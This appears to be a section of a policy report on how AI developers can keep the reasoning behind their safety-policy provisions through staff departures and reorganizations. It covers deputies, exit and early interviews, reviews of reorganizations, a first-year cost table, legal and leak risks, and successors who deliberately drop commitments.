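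AI developers often lack the time for a handover, and a company may cut off an employee's access to confidential files on the day they give notice. The most practical solution is a permanent deputy who takes part in decisions about the policy from the beginning. This also protects the company if two people leave together, as long as the deputy works closely enough with the policy's owner to know the reasons for those decisions but doesn't depend on the same manager or project.

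Even a long overlap between a provision's owner and their successor can fail if they spend it on urgent work. A successor who helps test a new model for six weeks will learn how to run the tests but may never discuss why the company runs them. The successor also hears only the owner's version of past disagreements, so the handover should include a conversation with someone who argued against the provision.

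The main cost of an overlap is a second salary. At the rates in the budget below, a two-week overlap costs $20,000 and an eight-week overlap costs $240,000. A deputy with another full-time job costs less but has less time to learn.

### Early interviews

A developer should interview people while they work there rather than wait for them to resign. The IAEA's list of methods includes the post-job briefing, a meeting held immediately after a task while people still remember the details. For a safety policy, a good time for the interview is the week after each revision. Axios reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, so even a yearly interview could come too late for someone in a similar position.

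The interviewer could adapt the critical decision method and go through the history of one provision instead of one emergency. Useful questions include:

- Which earlier draft would you have been willing to publish, and what changed your mind?
- Which number are you least sure about?
- Who disagreed, and how would they describe their objection?
- What harmless-looking change would worry you most?

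The interviewer needs to understand the subject, have permission to hear sensitive details, and have no say over the expert's pay or promotion. Few people will meet all three requirements, so an experienced colleague from another safety team may be the best choice.

People also tend to make a past decision sound more orderly than it was. Interviewing two authors separately helps, because differences between their accounts show where the reasons were unclear or disputed. The interviewer then adds the answers to the rationale record. Each interview might take 10 to 25 hours of staff time, including preparation and writing up.

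### Safety review of reorganizations

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

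Both descriptions could fit the same arrangement, and it might be a good one, since specialists may do better work beside others in their field. Retaining know-why depends on whether every provision still has an owner who knows the reasons for it. Provisions that cover several kinds of risk, such as rules on how often to test, are the easiest to leave without an owner when work is divided by subject.

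Before such a change, managers could list each provision's present and future owners, who will have access to the evidence, and who can approve changes. Any provision without a future owner would need one before the change went ahead. A developer can limit these reviews to changes that affect a safety team, an owner or a deputy, so that most of the company can reorganize as it likes.

AI developers have no equivalent of Britain's nuclear regulator, which can order a halt, so someone inside the company must have that power. Otherwise managers may announce the reorganization first and fill in the form later, as happened at Sellafield. Managers could also misuse the review to protect their own departments. The main drawback is delay, which could be serious if the company wants to fix a team that isn't working.

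### A first-year budget

The figures below are assumptions, apart from the number of provisions, which roughly follows Zhu's counts. An hour of staff time costs $250 in the low case and $750 in the high case, including pay, shares and overheads. A 2,000-hour year therefore costs $500,000 or $1.5 million per person.

| Practice | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale records | 40 provisions × 4 hours = 160 hours | $40,000 | 70 provisions × 16 hours = 1,120 hours | $840,000 |
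| Policy authority | A tenth of a job = 200 hours | $50,000 | Half a job = 1,000 hours | $750,000 |
| Knowledge audit | 10 hours | $2,500 | 40 hours | $30,000 |
| Overlap | 1 post × 2 weeks = 80 hours | $20,000 | 2 posts × 8 weeks = 640 hours | $480,000 |
| Interviews | 3 people × 10 hours = 30 hours | $7,500 | 8 people × 25 hours = 200 hours | $150,000 |
| Reviews of reorganizations | 1 review × 20 hours | $5,000 | 4 reviews × 60 hours = 240 hours | $180,000 |
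| **Total** | **500 hours** | **$125,000** | **3,240 hours** | **$2,430,000** |

The low case takes a quarter of a person-year and the high case about one and a half person-years. The estimates for records include reviewers' time and, in the high case, lawyers' time.

The hours needed in later years depend on how many material changes the company makes to its policy. Zhu found 86 in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but only five in the minor revision that followed. At one record per change and 4 to 16 hours per record, the rewrite would have required 344 to 1,376 hours and the minor revision 20 to 80.

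A developer could instead record nothing and reconstruct the reasons when someone needs them. A study of software changes gives some idea of how well this works. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the messages, discussions and comments connected with 63 changes to widely used programs. The search took about 83 hours, or 1.3 hours per change. They found the goal of 61 changes, but the need behind only 34. They found no mention of constraints on the design, and found rejected alternatives for nine changes, though for some of the others the programmers may never have considered an alternative.

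Rebuilding the reasons for a safety provision would take longer, because the discussions are longer and some are confidential. If it takes five times as long as recording them at the start, each provision would take 20 hours in the low case and 80 in the high case, and rebuilding the reasons for all of them would cost $200,000 or $4.2 million. Counting only savings in staff time, the records alone would pay for themselves if the company would otherwise have to rebuild the reasons for more than one provision in five. For the full program, that share would have to be about 60 percent, which seems unlikely in most companies.

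But this comparison leaves out the most important benefits. The overlap and interviews also pass on skills and can capture reasons that nobody wrote down, which a search can't recover. If a company doesn't know the reason for a threshold and wrongly relaxes it, the damage could be far greater than any cost in the budget. No one has good figures for how often that would happen.

AI tools will make rebuilding cheaper. Sun and colleagues built one that found 93 percent of the sentences that gave a reason. Nearly half of the sentences it picked out did not give one, so a person still has to check the results.

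A developer that doubts the value of the full program could begin with an audit, interviews and records for its ten most important provisions. That would cost $20,000 on the low assumptions and $300,000 on the high ones. Numerical thresholds are a good place to start. Google's threshold for AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. A later version referred only to "historical rates", although Google's announcement described its capability levels as sharper. Zhu lists this among several thresholds that lost a number. A successor who wanted to restore the figure would need to know why Google had removed it.

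### Costs that are not money

Experts' time is scarcer than the budget suggests. If authors do half the work on the records and three people wrote most of the provisions, each would spend about 27 hours in the low case and 187 in the high case. The high case is almost five working weeks, and the company needs the same people to test its next model. Language models can write first drafts of the records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group whose participants already used AI to write decision records but insisted that people should judge the reasons.

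Records can also slow down revisions, which would be dangerous if a company discovered a new threat and couldn't tighten a safeguard until someone had finished the paperwork. The company could let stricter rules take effect immediately and allow two weeks for the record, but require a complete record before loosening any rule. Managers might then call a looser rule a clarification to avoid that requirement. Zhu's definition would help decide whether the change is material, which it is if it alters a commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how binding the commitment is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result.

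Exposure in lawsuits is harder to deal with, especially for entries such as the dissent in the sample record. A company can have its own lawyers review each record before filing it and correct careless wording, such as a guess stated as a fact. But lawyers who want to minimize the legal risk will also remove the doubts and disagreements, which a successor most needs. The policy authority should therefore have the final say on content, and the lawyers should have to explain any deletion.

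Keeping no records also carries legal risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 US case in which the court found that not having a working radio receiver on a tugboat breached the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might reason similarly about a company that no longer knew why it had set a safety threshold because it would not spend a few hours writing down the reasons. This is only an analogy, and no court is known to have applied it to an AI developer's records.

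Leaks are another risk. The company can split each record into a page for all safety staff and a sealed part that only a few people can open. In the sample, the details of the practice task and the trial data would be sealed. Sealing reduces the harm from a leak but makes the sealed part easier to forget. At least two people should have access, and they should check every year that they can still open and understand it. A court could still order the company to hand over a sealed record.

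Some employees will write records to make a decision look good. They may list only weak alternatives or leave out a commercial reason, and they will be more tempted to do so if regulators or journalists are likely to read the record. Asking the people who opposed the decision to write the entry on dissent should help, though some will decline to sign it. A newcomer could also test the record by trying to answer a practical question with it, which won't be possible if it contains only praise for the decision.

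A developer could deposit copies of its records with an independent evaluator or a government institute, which can stop it from improving them afterwards. If it doesn't want to share the text, it could deposit only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single word in the file changes the code. Zhu stored such fingerprints for every published framework in his collection. Developers had replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, and Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its change log against them.

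A fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that the company wrote it honestly. It is also useless if the company loses the original file. A custodian with the full text avoids that problem, but it could leak the text, close, or lose the staff who understand it. The EU's AI Office already receives signatories' updated frameworks, so it could keep a complete history of the texts without a new system. To hold the sealed reasons as well, it would need much better security and the companies' trust.

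### Successors who want to drop the rule

All six practices depend on successors wanting to understand the rules they inherit. The most serious objection is that successors may understand a rule perfectly and still want to get rid of it, and a record can't make them keep it.

OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in 2024, almost immediately after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. Forgetfulness can't explain the shortage, because the promise was less than a year old and widely known. Forgetfulness doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February 2026 either. The company explained its decision at length, and its leaders knew why they had made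 the promise but decided that circumstances had changed.

Commercial pressure makes such decisions more likely. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded to promote safety is under pressure to maximize profits, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier. A rationale record does not reduce that pressure, and determined managers could rewrite the conditions for change before changing the rule.

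The objection holds for deliberate reversals, but companies also drop provisions by accident or without noticing what they protect. Zhu found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that developers were less likely to identify a weakening than a strengthening. The study doesn't show how many of these changes companies made with full knowledge of the original reasons. Editors cutting a long document can easily delete a commitment that nobody present remembers writing, and records would help most in such cases.

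They can also make a deliberate reversal harder to disguise. With the sample record, a manager who wants to raise the limit after a competitor's release has to propose overriding a condition that the committee approved. The manager may be right, and the committee may agree. But the biologist who dissented, or a board member, can ask what has changed since September and compare the answer with the record. Without the record, the manager would only have to replace one number with another, and there might be no discussion.

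That only works if someone with power asks the question. A developer could require its board to approve any change that loosens a provision, and could publish the change and the reasons for it a month before it takes effect. Outside evaluators could read the sealed part and report whether the stated conditions had been met. These rules are much stronger than a record alone, but the company can usually repeal them. To prevent that, someone outside the company would need the authority to refuse changes, as the NRC can when a reactor operator asks to change a limit in its licence.
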